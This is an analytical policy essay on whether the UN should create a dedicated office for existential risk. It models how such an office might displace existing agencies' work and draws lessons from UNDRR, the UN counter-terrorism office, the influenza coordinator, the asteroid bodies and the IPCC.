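The Global Priorities Project proposed a UN Office of Existential Risk Reduction. The office would support research into existential risks and connect it with the parts of the UN that help states coordinate when they are engaged in risky activities. It would also alert the whole UN system quickly if a new risk appeared without warning. The project thought a central coordinator could be very valuable because existential risk falls under so many mandates that agencies might each leave a task to the others.

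The office would begin as a team inside an existing body while it built up its abilities. The project named two possible hosts, the disaster-risk office (then UNISDR, now UNDRR) and the Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA), which organises emergency relief. It warned that both tend to focus on more familiar, recurring disasters. The team might become a separate office once it could support itself, or if new technologies made the risks larger. Alternatively, the Secretary-General could set up a high-level panel on the subject.

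The proposal gives no staff number, budget or draft mandate, but it does state that the office would need lasting funding. To get it, the staff would have to show their value and guarantee that they would not take resources from existing institutions. The office might also need a member state to champion it. The project expected disagreements over jurisdiction and significant barriers to coordination. It also warned that a weak institution could give others the sense that "these risks are no longer their problem" without the power to achieve anything itself.

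The project began with 107 ideas from its own staff and two expert meetings, scored them, and cut them to 17, then 6, then 3. A UN centre for existential risk was among the 17, but the project made it only one option within a broader recommendation to build international attention, alongside declarations, reports, training courses and representatives for future generations. The researchers rejected a separate forecasting body because an organisation for existential risk could decide for itself how much forecasting to do.

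The document acknowledges that the UN could adopt every one of its options and get no tangible results, and that the risks might fall significantly without the UN. It expresses the hope that more attention would lend legitimacy to people already working on the problem, or persuade even one senior official to make it a personal mission. The document therefore makes a modest case for an office, and it also gives the clearest warning against one.

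### The 2021 letter to Guterres

The Millennium Project's proposal grew out of an online conference on 1 March 2021 that drew about a thousand people from 65 countries. The Project published a first version that April as *Proposed UN Office of Strategic Threats* (2021). An open letter appeared that June in *200 leaders call for new UN Office to coordinate global research* (2021). Its signatories came to include the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and the Nobel peace laureate Oscar Arias.

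The letter asked Guterres to welcome and facilitate a General Assembly resolution that would give the Secretariat a mandate to study whether such an office was feasible. It did not ask him to create the office. Requesting a study first was sensible, because the study could have estimated the cost and the overlap with existing agencies before anyone committed money.

The proposed office would "identify, monitor, anticipate, and coordinate research" on long-term threats to humanity. It would also look for ways the threats might interact, and serve governments, international organisations, companies and academics. A memo attached to the letter also proposed that the office coordinate efforts to prevent the threats. That is a much larger job, because an office can coordinate research with a good database and some meetings, but to coordinate prevention it would have to influence what WHO, the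 IAEA and national governments do.

The memo's list of threats includes familiar ones, such as loss of control of AI, nuclear escalation and asteroid collisions, as well as particle accelerator accidents, self-replicating nanotechnology and a weakening of the Earth's magnetic field. It leaves out super-volcanic eruptions, which the Global Priorities Project thought might be the most likely natural cause of extinction. By September, the published list had replaced catastrophic global warming with one of its possible results, the release of hydrogen sulphide from oceans that had lost their oxygen. Without criteria for inclusion, the office would have begun with arguments over what belonged on the list.

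The Millennium Project's *Updates on the Open Letter to the UN Secretary-General* (2022) reports that the letter reached Guterres on 2 September 2021. He asked Glenn to meet Ayaka Suzuki, who directed the Strategic Planning and Monitoring Unit in his executive office, and the staff responsible for carrying out *Our Common Agenda*. Glenn then told the signatories that the thrust of their proposal was "now in the UN report", and quoted the report's paragraph on defining existential risks.

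This was generous to the UN. *Our Common Agenda* came out on 10 September, eight days after the letter arrived, so its text must have been nearly complete by then. Its main tool for monitoring these risks was a regular report, planned for every five years according to *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, which also describes a proposed Emergency Platform for complex global crises. A report every few years does some of the identifying that the letter asked for, but it does not coordinate anything.

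The Millennium Project turned to helping the UN with its own plans. It asked experts to assess five foresight proposals in *Our Common Agenda* through a Delphi study, in which participants see one another's answers and can revise their own. Mindplex's *The United Nations and our uncertain future* lists the proposals: a Summit of the Future, a new role for the dormant Trusteeship Council, a UN Futures Lab, regular foresight and risk reports, and an envoy for future generations. The experts rated all five highly, but the proposals did not include an office for strategic threats.

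The summit took place in 2024, and the first Global Risk Report followed in 2025. Nobody appears to have carried out the feasibility study. In December 2025 the March 2022 update was still the only post under its tag on The Millennium Project's website. This is weak evidence, since a study could have gone unannounced, but The Millennium Project had gathered 200 signatures for one and would probably have mentioned it.

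### The case for leaving it to the agencies

The strongest argument for shared responsibility is that existing agencies have legal powers that would not transfer to a new office. States have agreed to report outbreaks to WHO and to let IAEA inspectors into nuclear sites, and those powers took years to negotiate. Agency staff also know which laboratories and ministries answer their emails, and a small central team would have to learn this from them.

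Cost matters more now than it did in 2017. CIL (2026), a digest of UN news from Singapore's Centre for International Law, reports that a shortage of cash continued to hamper UN agencies in late 2025. UN Women, the World Food Programme and OCHA all said funding cuts were affecting critical operations. OCHA is one of the two hosts the Global Priorities Project suggested. A relief agency that is cutting operations is unlikely to welcome a team that studies events that may never happen, and its donors may ask why it has one. Guterres was also proposing institutional changes under UN80 at the time, and a plan for another office would conflict with them.

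A new office with "existential risk" in its title would also take on the subject's reputation. *Global existential risks* (2023), from the Canadian government's foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada, found growing scepticism about existential risk, its philosophical foundations and the motives of some of its best-known supporters. It also noted that endorsements from technology billionaires and the effective altruism movement had given the idea momentum. A food security specialist at FAO can plan for a failed harvest without being associated with those supporters or facing that scepticism.

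Shared responsibility is close to what the UN has today, and it has left no agency clearly responsible for planning for a global harvest failure. Telling every agency to take existential risk seriously would not settle who writes that plan. If states choose shared responsibility, they still have to assign the tasks that no single agency covers, check whether they have been done, and pay for the staff time.

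### How an office becomes siloed

A new office meant to connect other agencies could become siloed itself. This would probably happen gradually, through decisions that each seemed reasonable.

An exclusive mandate might discourage other agencies from working on existential risk. Suppose the founding resolution names the office as the UN's focal point for existential risk. A WHO official who wants to run an exercise on an engineered pathogen then has to ask whether this is still WHO's job. If the office objects, or takes three months to reply, the official has an easy reason to do something else.

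A separate budget makes this worse. The staff have to show donors what their money bought, and it is much easier to show them a report with the office's name on the cover than to show that a conversation with the office improved a WHO plan. The office therefore has an incentive to publish its own reports and run its own exercises, even when an agency could do them better.

The office would also acquire its own constituency in its natural supporters, the researchers who study existential risk and the foundations that fund them. They would supply many of its recruits and much of its praise. If they also judge whether the office succeeds, its managers will listen to them before they listen to a health ministry, and the agencies will see this.

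Disputes over jurisdiction then reinforce the separation. An engineered pandemic could belong to the office because it is an existential risk, to WHO because it is a disease, or to the Biological Weapons Convention because someone made it deliberately. Each has reason to claim the work when it is funded and to disown it when something goes wrong. Officials arguing over who leads are also less willing to share drafts and data.

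Under the 2017 proposal, the team would have less to defend at first because it would sit inside another body, without its own building, governing board or budget line. But if the team hopes to become a separate office, it has a reason to build up programmes it can take with it.

### A simple model of displacement

Displaced responsibility is the effort lost when organisations stop working on a problem because a new body seems responsible for it. The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate how much displacement it would take for an office to do harm.

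Let *E* be the effort that existing agencies put into existential risk, measured in full-time staff. A new office adds *s* staff. Better coordination makes the existing effort more productive by a share *g*, and displacement removes a share *d* of it. Then:

**net change = s + gE − dE**

The office does harm when *d* is greater than *g* + *s*/*E*, where *d* is the share of their work on the problem that the agencies drop, *g* is the productivity they gain from coordination, *s* is the office's staff, and *E* is the number of agency staff already on the problem. Suppose the agencies have 100 people on the problem and the office hires 10. If coordination doesn't make the agencies more productive, the office does harm once they drop more than 10% of their work. If coordination makes them 5% more productive, the limit rises to 15%.

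| Existing effort (*E*) | Office staff (*s*) | Coordination gain (*g*) | Office does harm once *d* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| 100 | 10 | 5% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5% | 6% |

The value of a dedicated office depends heavily on how many people already work on the hazard. Where almost nobody does, as with super-volcanic eruptions, ten new staff would be a real addition and would displace little existing work. Where a thousand people already do, the office's effect on their work matters much more than the ten extra staff. Improving coordination by 5% would be equivalent to adding 50 people, while displacing 5% of the existing effort would be equivalent to losing 50. In a crowded field, the office should therefore spend its time helping the agencies and very little on its own studies.

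The result also depends on where the money comes from. If states pay for the ten posts by cutting ten posts in the agencies, the office adds no staff overall and does harm if *d* exceeds *g*. This is why the 2017 proposal's guarantee about other institutions' resources is so important, but it would be hard to keep during a cash shortage.

Coordination also takes time. If each of 100 agency staff spent one day in twenty on the office's meetings and questionnaires, that would use up the equivalent of five full-time posts. The office would have to make the rest of their work about 5% more productive just to make up for the lost time.

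The model counts all effort as equally valuable, which it isn't. If two agencies maintain the same database and one stops, the model records a loss even though nothing of value is gone. But if an agency drops the only plan for an engineered pathogen, losing that one post could do more harm than the new office does good.

It also treats *g* and *d* as unrelated, but the design of the office affects both. Displacement probably depends on how much the office appears to be in charge, and so on its title and publicity. The coordination gain depends on what its staff know and whether agency heads take their calls. The worst design would be an office with a grand title and a small budget, which is quite likely when states want to be seen to act without spending much.

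### What is known about displacement

Nobody has measured *d* for existential risk. The Global Priorities Project describes displacement as plausible, both for a UN office and for a commissioner to represent future generations, but gives no figure for either. It found little evidence on how well institutions for future generations work, and thought such evidence would be hard to gather systematically because few countries have tried them and those that have are unlike the rest.

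The same report discusses a similar worry about solar geoengineering. If governments support research into cooling the planet, they may feel less pressure to cut emissions. The researchers thought it unclear whether this would happen, and suggested a public agreement that the technology does not excuse a failure to cut emissions. A mandate for a new office could likewise declare that every agency keeps its existing duties. This declaration would be easy to include and critics could quote it, but an agency could still quietly drop the subject.

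Displacement could even be negative if the office led the agencies to do more. An exercise on a smallpox outbreak showed how badly prepared the United States was, and according to the Global Priorities Project, this was part of the reason the government bought enough vaccine for every citizen in 2002. A UN office that ran such exercises might have a similar effect on WHO or health ministries. But this is one favourable example from a rich country that could act on the result immediately.

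Nobody has counted how much work agencies already do on existential risk, and most of the relevant staff do not describe their work that way. To find out whether a new body displaces this work, states need to record, before it opens, how many people in each agency work on the most extreme scenarios and which plans and exercises they have scheduled. A second count two or three years later would give a rough estimate of the displacement. Budget cuts could easily cause the same decline, so the body should start with some hazards and leave others until later. If work declined only on the hazards it had taken up, displacement would be the more likely explanation.

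### Forms in between

States don't have to choose between a separate office and no new arrangement at all. There are at least four intermediate forms.

| Form | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted team | A few staff work full time on existential risk inside a host agency, which houses and administers them | The host's priorities take over |
| Inter-agency group | Agencies send representatives to a standing group and decide by agreement | Members have other jobs and can block one another |
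| Jointly sponsored programme | Several agencies pay for and govern one programme with its own staff | It is costly and can grow into a separate agency |
| Lead agency | One agency takes charge of the subject for the whole system | Other agencies may leave the problem to it |

Appointing a lead agency is the simplest option, since the UN's programme committee can already choose one organisation to lead on a theme. It is also the option most likely to make other existing bodies leave the work to someone else. If WHO led on existential risk, officials elsewhere could fairly conclude that it was WHO's responsibility, and WHO would naturally give most of its attention to pandemics.

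A jointly sponsored programme would have enough staff to do serious work, and its sponsors would have a financial reason to use the results. But it would take the longest to negotiate, and agencies that are cutting their own posts are unlikely to contribute much. Because it would have its own staff and budget, it would also face most of the pressures that turn an office into a silo.

An inter-agency group like UN-Water leaves responsibility with the agencies, so it should displace little of their own work. But nobody in the group would have existential risk as a main task, so urgent crises would crowd it out, as they do elsewhere.

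A hosted team deals with that difficulty directly. The International Risk Governance Council was a non-profit outside the UN that worked on emerging and systemic risks. According to *The International Risk Governance Council*, it was an independent foundation in Geneva from 2003 to 2012, then was hosted by a Swiss university, the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, until 2023. The 2017 proposal has a team start with a host and later become independent, but the Council took the reverse path, so a separate organisation is not always the more mature form.

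The arrangement could also be temporary. The Global Priorities Project suggested that a core group of states and interested bodies could work on engineered pandemics alongside the existing institutions, then report back at their formal meetings. This would not require changing anyone's mandate. A high-level panel could do something similar for all existential risks, but it would dissolve after its report, and nobody would be left to check whether the agencies had acted on it.

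The best choice on present evidence is a small hosted team that serves an inter-agency group. The agencies would keep their duties, and a few people would have time reserved for coordination. In the model, such a team adds few staff and takes little money from others, so it can be worthwhile even if it improves coordination only slightly, as long as it stays inconspicuous enough to displace very little existing work. The evidence for this is mostly reasoning about incentives, and a good measurement of displacement could overturn it.

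The disaster-risk office is the better of the two hosts that the Global Priorities Project named, because it has already worked on existential risk and OCHA is short of money for relief. But floods and earthquakes will draw its managers' attention away from existential risk every year. The agreement with the office would have to bar it from reassigning the team during an emergency or using the team's funds to cover a shortfall elsewhere in its budget.

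## What happened to earlier coordinating bodies

The case for a small hosted team rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, and the UN's earlier coordinators are a better guide to how such bodies behave in practice. A coordinating body convenes, informs and advises other organisations, and runs few or no programmes of its own. Of four bodies that began this way, those for disaster reduction and counter-terrorism now run large programmes, while those for pandemic influenza and asteroids stayed small.

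A coordinating body that adds its own programmes, such as training courses, competes for donors with the agencies it is supposed to bring together, and its managers have less time for coordination. This growth is not necessarily a failure, because member states may want the programmes.

### Disaster reduction

The UN's disaster-risk office, now UNDRR, began as the secretariat of the International Strategy for Disaster Reduction (UNISDR), which the General Assembly established in 2000. According to *United Nations International Strategy for Disaster Reduction (UNISDR) Secretariat Evaluation* (2010), by the consultancy Dalberg Global Development Advisers, the secretariat's original mission was to be the UN system's focal point for coordinating disaster reduction and to make sure that the work of UN bodies and regional organisations fitted together. Neither task requires projects in individual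 countries.

The secretariat's job soon expanded. In 2005, 168 governments adopted the Hyogo Framework for Action, a ten-year plan to reduce losses from disasters, and the secretariat took on helping to carry it out and monitoring progress. An evaluation that year recommended narrowing the secretariat's tasks and defining them more clearly. The 2006 reforms instead gave the secretariat more bodies to serve, adding a management board, a scientific committee, a revised inter-agency group, a global conference every two years, and regional, national and thematic forums.

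Dalberg carried out the second evaluation at the request of the secretariat's head and its main donors. Most of the people it interviewed thought the UN needed a champion for disaster reduction and that UNISDR was the right one. They gave it most credit for raising awareness and were less impressed with its coordination, which was its original purpose. UNISDR was good at convening meetings but did too little to set the agenda or follow up. The thematic groups it had helped to set up served their purposes only to a limited extent. UNISDR also sometimes strayed outside its core mandate, especially by taking an operational role at country level.

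Dalberg blamed this partly on a broad mandate and on work plans that did not make clear who was responsible for what. Demand for the secretariat's services was also growing, and it had little guidance on which requests to refuse. Dalberg advised it to choose a narrower strategy, limit its involvement in producing publications, and issue only those for which there was demand. But Dalberg also wanted a well-supported regional presence and stronger leadership from the secretariat's new head, a Special Representative of the Secretary-General appointed in 2009. A manager could have used the evaluation to justify either cutting back or expanding.

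In the same year, the UN's internal auditors, the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), examined whether the UNISDR secretariat's governance and structure served its mandate. According to UNISDR's summary, one conclusion of OIOS's *Audit report* (2010) was that the secretariat's arrangements needed a review so that it could manage its finances more effectively.

UNDRR now does much of its work in individual countries. Its annual report for 2025 lists technical assistance to 94 countries, support for early-warning systems in 77, and training for 11,370 people. These figures mostly measure activity rather than results. In Yemen, UNDRR assessed flood risks at seven sites for displaced people, and in Timor-Leste it helped organise a tsunami-awareness week. Such projects may well save lives, but a development agency could run them.

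UNDRR still coordinates. It convenes the UN's inter-agency working group on disaster risk, and it runs a monitoring system through which 171 countries have reported on at least one target of the Sendai Framework, the successor to Hyogo. The Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews organisations across the UN system, called the monitoring system instrumental in allowing countries to report their progress (JIU 2019).

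The same review shows how much a coordinator can achieve by improving other organisations' work. From 2012 to 2017, UNDRR's budget made up only 4.7% of the money that organisations reported spending on disaster risk reduction. If UNDRR had helped other organisations use the remaining 95.3% even 5% more effectively, the benefit would have been worth about as much as its entire budget (5% of 95.3% is 4.8%). No project in a single country could come close to this, but a gain spread over dozens of agencies is hard to show to a donor.

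### Counter-terrorism

The UN's counter-terrorism coordinator grew much faster, and mainly because of a few donors.

The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT) began as the Counter-Terrorism Implementation Task Force, which brought together the UN bodies that worked on terrorism. The task force's office was part of the Department of Political Affairs until 2017. The Global Center on Cooperative Security (2022), a non-governmental organisation, describes how Guterres then created UNOCT by moving the office out of the department and placing it under a new Under-Secretary-General.

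Just Security's *Time for Rightsizing* (2025) lists five parts of the new office's mandate: leading on the General Assembly's counter-terrorism mandates, coordinating the UN's activities, giving governments training and technical help ("capacity building"), raising money, and making sure the UN system gave counter-terrorism due priority. A body told to coordinate, deliver services and raise money will probably put most of its effort into whatever the money is for, so the mandate itself encouraged growth.

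A Saudi contribution funded the creation of the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre in 2011, before UNOCT existed, and the Centre became the UN's main provider of counter-terrorism training. UNOCT absorbed the Centre in 2017 and took on its budget and its relationship with Saudi Arabia. UNOCT added a second branch, for special projects and innovation, after a 2018 agreement with Qatar, according to its *September in Review 2025* (2025).

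By April 2024 UNOCT had received more than $370 million in voluntary contributions and had about 200 staff, 55 of them in posts funded by the UN's regular budget (Rutenbar, Bonnefont and Praxl-Tabuchi, 2024, *The UN Counter Terrorism Agenda and its Linkages to Broader Prevention Peacebuilding*). A year later contributions had reached $402 million, and by September 2025 nearly half of staff worked outside New York.

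The office had started with seven staff, according to an article in Just Security. As donors paid for more projects, UNOCT asked member states for more permanent posts, saying it needed a sustainable footing. The article's author, who had also criticised the UN's counter-terrorism work on behalf of the campaign group Saferworld, argues that the posts were needed only because of the Saudi and Qatari money. If so, voluntary contributions from two states increased what every member state pays.

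UNOCT had a reasonable case for some of the posts, since coordinating dozens of organisations takes people. Just Security's *UN Budget vs. Rhetoric*, which also criticises the expansion, reports the argument that eight regular-budget staff were too few to coordinate the UN's counter-terrorism work. But the office could have hired coordinators without running so many projects.

The best independent evidence is OIOS's *Evaluation of the United Nations Office of Counter-Terrorism* (2025), which covers 2020 to 2024. The evaluation found that UNOCT's activities were in line with its mandate, but put too much emphasis on delivering its own capacity building and too little on coordinating what the rest of the UN delivered. It also found that UNOCT's work in Iraq, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Uzbekistan had strengthened those governments' capacities, although it was less clear that the gains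 would last.

Government officials widely appreciated UNOCT's help, but the organisations it was supposed to coordinate were critical of how effective that help was. Both groups may have been right, though only the organisations were well placed to judge UNOCT as a coordinator. A coordinating body that surveys only the governments it trains could get excellent ratings while neglecting coordination, its main job.

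According to the full evaluation, cited in *Beyond Incremental Reform* (Praxl-Tabuchi, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026), all five of UNOCT's substantive offices, including the branch responsible for coordination, were running capacity-building projects and had begun to compete with one another. The Terrorism Prevention Branch of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime had been working in the field since 1997.

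The Global Center on Cooperative Security, which wants the UN to put human rights at the centre of counter-terrorism, produced the report with funding from three European governments. The report draws on consultations with more than 100 people from civil society, member states and the UN. OIOS reached a similar conclusion about UNOCT's priorities, so the criticism doesn't depend on the Center's politics.

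The donors' preferences also shaped what UNOCT did. The General Assembly's counter-terrorism strategy has four pillars, and states have repeatedly asked for balanced work on all of them. Praxl-Tabuchi and colleagues found that UNOCT concentrated on the two that strengthen states' security capacities. Its section for human rights and gender, set up in 2022, remained the smallest of its substantive offices. The human rights unit lost one of its three regular-budget officers to budget cuts.

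Regular reviews did not restrain any of this. The General Assembly has reviewed the strategy every two or three years since 2008, and the resulting resolution grew from 14 operative paragraphs in the first review to 123 in the eighth. Just Security's *After a Failed U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Review* (2026) reports that in the ninth, in mid-2026, states proposed edits to nearly every paragraph, could not agree, and adopted almost the same text as before, with the United States, Israel and Argentina voting against it. States usually added to the text when they agreed and kept the old text when they could not. A scheduled review therefore does little to limit a body's growth if the body continues by default.

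OIOS made five important recommendations to UNOCT in 2025, and its public record lists none as implemented. UNOCT may just have had little time. It did open a public database of its funding in March 2026, after years of requests from states and civil society, so outside pressure can have some effect.

### Pandemic influenza

In the 2000s, when governments feared that bird flu would cause a human pandemic, the UN set up a small temporary office under a UN System Influenza Coordinator (UNSIC). Unlike the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT), it worked mainly through a common plan and a shared fund.

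UNHCR's *United Nations Central Fund for Influenza Action (CFIA)* describes a single fund that supported urgent, unfunded parts of a joint action plan. UN organisations wrote the plan, which had seven objectives, and donors could pay into the fund. The UN Development Programme's trust-fund office administered the fund, and a steering committee approved the allocations. An agency could therefore get money for an unfunded task in the plan while keeping responsibility for the work.

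This gave agencies a reason to take part in joint planning, one they would not have had if the coordinator could offer only advice. It also meant that a successful appeal for money did not automatically enlarge the coordinator's own office.

The shared plan also made it easier to respond when a pandemic did arrive, although a different virus caused it. WHO declared the H1N1 influenza pandemic in June 2009. About three weeks later the coordinator's office, UNSIC, issued *The influenza A H1N1 pandemic* (2009) on behalf of 15 organisations, including WHO, the World Bank, the World Food Programme and the civil aviation agency. The paper set out how they would support developing countries, and its annexes listed what WHO needed for a year and what the rest of the joint plan still lacked. Getting 15 organisations to put their names to one paper that quickly is impressive, and would have been much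 harder if they had first had to agree on how to work together.

Even so, pandemic coordination acquired some field staff. UNSIC's *Central Fund for Influenza Action Final Narrative Report* describes a coordination team inside OCHA, an existing agency, with a hub in Geneva and regional officers in Bangkok, Dakar, Johannesburg, Cairo and Panama. The team was a network of coordinators rather than a set of national projects. It received $1,485,000 from the pooled fund and $2,651,243 from other sources.

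The coordinator had much less influence over what governments did. With the World Bank, it gathered information from 148 countries on how prepared they were. According to results in an article published by Tudor Rose, 53% of national authorities had tested their pandemic plans in the previous 12 months, but only 25% had tested them both nationally and locally, and 38% had used the lessons to revise them. Most national plans were still not fully operational, and the office couldn't make health ministries fix them.

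Closing a temporary arrangement can also take years. Bile and Dunn conducted a lessons-learned exercise on the Central Fund for Influenza Action in April 2012 (*The Central Fund for Influenza Action*, 2012). The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office was still publishing annual accounts for the fund in May 2024 (*Central Fund for Influenza Action Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2023*, 2024). Keeping accounts costs little, but a body that is meant to end needs a plan for its money and records as well as a closing date.

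### Asteroids

The asteroid arrangements have stayed small because national space agencies do the expensive work. The UN office that serves the mission-planning group does not need its own telescopes or spacecraft.

The membership rules help too. Rhodes and Kemp note that participants in the mission-planning group must be able to contribute to space missions. This requirement could easily have limited the arrangement to rich countries, but the UN's outer space committee, which considers the group's work, had 92 member states when they wrote and was open to all others.

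The asteroid bodies keep their role narrow and leave preparation for an actual impact largely to the general disaster system. A coordinator can stay small by leaving difficult work to others, but this only helps if they do that work.

The arrangement's good reputation also rests on weaker evidence than the criticisms of UNOCT. Rhodes and Kemp judged that it "seems to function well", but they did not evaluate its results. The arrangement may also face more pressure to grow. They expect companies to eventually mine asteroids, and the UN committee may then have to decide who shares the benefits.

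### What separates the small ones

| Body | First task | Where the money goes | Main tool | Main weakness | Own programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNISDR, now UNDRR | Coordinate disaster reduction across the UN | Mostly to the office, from donors; $49.4 million in 2025 | A global framework that countries report on | Broad mandate and weak follow-up | Yes, with help to over 90 countries |
| Counter-terrorism task force, then UNOCT | Coordinate UN counter-terrorism work | To the office, mostly from donors; $402 million from 2017 to May 2025 | Training, and a coordination group of 46 organisations | Own projects come before coordination | Yes, with about 200 staff |
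| Influenza coordinator | Coordinate preparation for one kind of pandemic | To agencies, through a pooled fund | A joint plan linked to money | Many national plans remained untested | Few; some regional coordinators |
| Asteroid network and planning group | Share warnings and plan deflection missions | Stays mainly with national space agencies | Shared data and technical advice | Little preparation for an actual impact | No |

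The two bodies that grew differed most clearly from the other two in where the money went. Donors could pay the coordinators that grew to do projects, while in the other two, most of the money went to organisations that already did the work. This difference also has the clearest mechanism, since a project needs staff, the staff need managers, and the managers then need another project to keep the staff.

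The terms on which a patron pays matter more than how powerful the patron is. The asteroid network depends heavily on NASA, about as powerful a patron as a technical body could have, but NASA mostly spends its money on its own programmes and those of the scientists it supports. By contrast, Saudi Arabia and Qatar gave money to the UN's counter-terrorism work, and each contribution led to a new part of the organisation. A wealthy foundation or government that cared about existential risk could, with the best intentions, reshape a new body in the same way.

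The breadth of a body's mandate also seems to matter. People can usually agree on what falls outside detecting asteroids or preparing for influenza. But almost anything that makes a country safer can count as disaster reduction, and terrorism has no universally accepted legal definition, so UNDRR and UNOCT, the two bodies that grew, could always find another relevant activity. Existential risk looks more like their mandates because it covers many hazards and its definition is disputed. This is another reason to give the new body explicit tests for what it may work on.

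It is harder to tell whether a fixed term keeps a body small. Only the influenza office was temporary, and it also had a pooled fund and a single crisis to handle, so any of the three could explain why it stayed small. The asteroid bodies have also stayed small, with no end date. A fixed term may still be useful because it forces states to decide whether to continue, which the counter-terrorism reviews did not. But a body for existential risk could not disband at the end of an emergency, as a pandemic body can, because the risk of nuclear war or a super-eruption is ongoing.

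The two pairs also differ in what governments could get from them. A minister can ask UNDRR for help with an early-warning system or UNOCT for training, and both offices have reasons to agree. Few ministers would have asked the asteroid network for a project in their country. An existential risk body might also receive few such requests at first, but that could change if it began to offer national risk assessments or courses. These would be popular, and a young organisation that wanted support in the General Assembly would find it awkward to refuse requests for them.

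### Did other agencies stop working?

There is little sign that the coordinating body for counter-terrorism displaced responsibility from other organizations, since the rest of the field grew along with it. Praxl-Tabuchi and colleagues count three UN entities that cited counter-terrorism mandates in 2006 and 23 in 2025, and combined funding for the work rose by more than 350%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the field would probably have grown without a coordinator. The Security Council has adopted more than 40 resolutions on counter-terrorism since 2001, and some rich states were eager to pay for the work, so officials had a good chance of getting money to stay involved. Existential risk has no comparable support, and an official who already struggles to find time for engineered pandemics might be glad to hear that someone else is responsible.

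More than a decade after the UNISDR secretariat (now UNDRR) opened, other organisations still accounted for over 95% of reported disaster resources, so most of the work remained with them. Without a figure from before 2000, nobody can tell whether UNISDR encouraged them, discouraged them or made no difference.

The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT) competed with another UN unit by offering training that the unit already provided, and UNOCT's partners complained about the quality of its work. The Global Counter-Terrorism Coordination Compact, a coordination group founded in 2018, reduced some of the duplication. But UNOCT leads the Compact, so the organisation responsible for resolving overlaps was also causing some of them. For a body on existential risk, this kind of competition may be a more realistic danger than agencies leaving.

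### How far four cases can go

Four bodies are too few to separate the effects of money, breadth, patrons and time limits, especially since these factors tend to occur together. The four were also chosen because they resemble the proposed body or deal with relevant hazards, and a wider sample of UN coordinators might look different. They are a poor guide to two of the forms that a body on existential risk could take, because none of them is an inter-agency mechanism like UN-Water or a programme that several agencies jointly sponsor, like UNAIDS, the UN's programme on HIV and AIDS.

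The evidence is also uneven, because large organisations with large budgets attract evaluators and critics, while a small network can have serious faults that nobody investigates. A coordinator that stays small because it is ignored has not succeeded either. And we cannot know what would have happened without these bodies. If UNISDR had kept strictly to coordination and had no projects to show its donors, the UN might have neglected disaster reduction entirely.

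The finding about money is still worth acting on, because it fits all four cases, has a plausible mechanism and would be easy to build into a new body. The team's own funds should cover a small fixed staff. Any money it raises for projects should go to other organisations through a pooled fund that someone else administers, as is done for influenza.

### UNDRR as a host

UNDRR already has some of the connections that a host for such a team would need, through its inter-agency working group and its reporting system. It also has experience hosting a body with a separate purpose. It and the UN's project-services office jointly host the secretariat of the Santiago Network, which arranges technical help for developing countries that suffer losses from climate change.

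UNDRR's finances are less reassuring. It received $107.4 million for 2024 and 2025 together, about 20% less than the $135 million it needed. Contributions fell from $58.0 million in 2024 to $49.4 million in 2025, and only 29% of the 2025 money was flexible core funding. The office depends on donors who mostly choose what they pay for. If one of them offered to fund national workshops on catastrophic risk, UNDRR's managers would find it hard to refuse, and the team would be the obvious choice to run them.

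Hosting the team at UNDRR therefore carries two risks. Floods and earthquakes could distract the team, or it could succeed as UNDRR did, by becoming popular with governments and taking on projects for them. A rule against reassigning staff in an emergency would not prevent the second, so the hosting agreement would also have to bar the team from running country projects, even when a donor offers to pay the full cost.

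## Pooling knowledge across different risks

A team barred from running country projects would spend most of its time on information. Much of it already exists, because climate scientists, epidemiologists, astronomers and arms-control specialists assess the hazards in their own fields. But they write for different readers and rarely use the same definitions or time periods. To pool what they know, the team would have to collect these assessments, put them on a common scale, look for causes and consequences that several hazards share, and publish where experts disagree.

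Collecting knowledge about different risks is the easy part, and the Global Challenges Foundation already does some of it outside the UN. Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth's Stability, New Report Warns* (2025) describes the foundation's latest report, which covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, military AI and asteroids. The foundation now publishes a new edition every two years.

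Putting risks on a common scale takes more work, because someone has to make each estimate refer to the same outcome over the same period. Rhodes and Kemp's estimate of one super-eruption in about 17,000 years comes to roughly 0.6% per century. Suppose a disease specialist puts the chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity at 0.1% a year. If that risk stays constant, it comes to about 9.5% per century, or 16 times the figure for eruptions. But many super-eruptions might kill far fewer people than that. If only one in ten killed a tenth of humanity, the comparable figure for eruptions would be 0.06%, and the pandemic would be about 160 times as likely.

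Of all the work involved in pooling knowledge, specialists are least likely to look for the consequences their risks share. Suppose that nuclear war, a super-eruption and an asteroid had chances of 3%, 0.5% and 0.01% of ruining harvests worldwide this century. Asteroid specialists could hardly justify a food plan on the basis of a 0.01% chance. A food planner needs the combined chance, which is about 3.5% if the three risks are independent.

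The UN has tried several ways of doing this kind of work, and they differ mainly in how much control governments have over the text.

### The climate panel

The World Meteorological Organization and UNEP founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It reviews published research and does none of its own. Its procedure has four main steps:

1. Governments agree on the outline of a report and nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists chooses among the nominees.
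2. The authors, who are unpaid, write a draft, and other experts comment on it.
3. The authors revise the draft and write a short summary for policymakers. Experts and governments comment on both.
4. Government delegates meet the authors and approve the summary line by line, by consensus. They accept the full report without negotiating each sentence.

A full assessment takes five to eight years, but its summary carries unusual political weight because a government can't easily dismiss a sentence that its own delegate approved. Even people who oppose climate policies are often careful to say they accept the panel's main findings.

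Consensus also lets a few governments delay or weaken a sentence. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the full report, so any distortion in the summary is more likely to be an omission or excessive caution. The panel's central budget was only about $4.5 million in 2016, but this excludes the authors' time, which their employers in effect pay for.

This procedure would work badly for some existential risks. The nuclear-armed states would have to agree to every line about nuclear war, and an assessment of AI could be out of date before delegates met to approve it.

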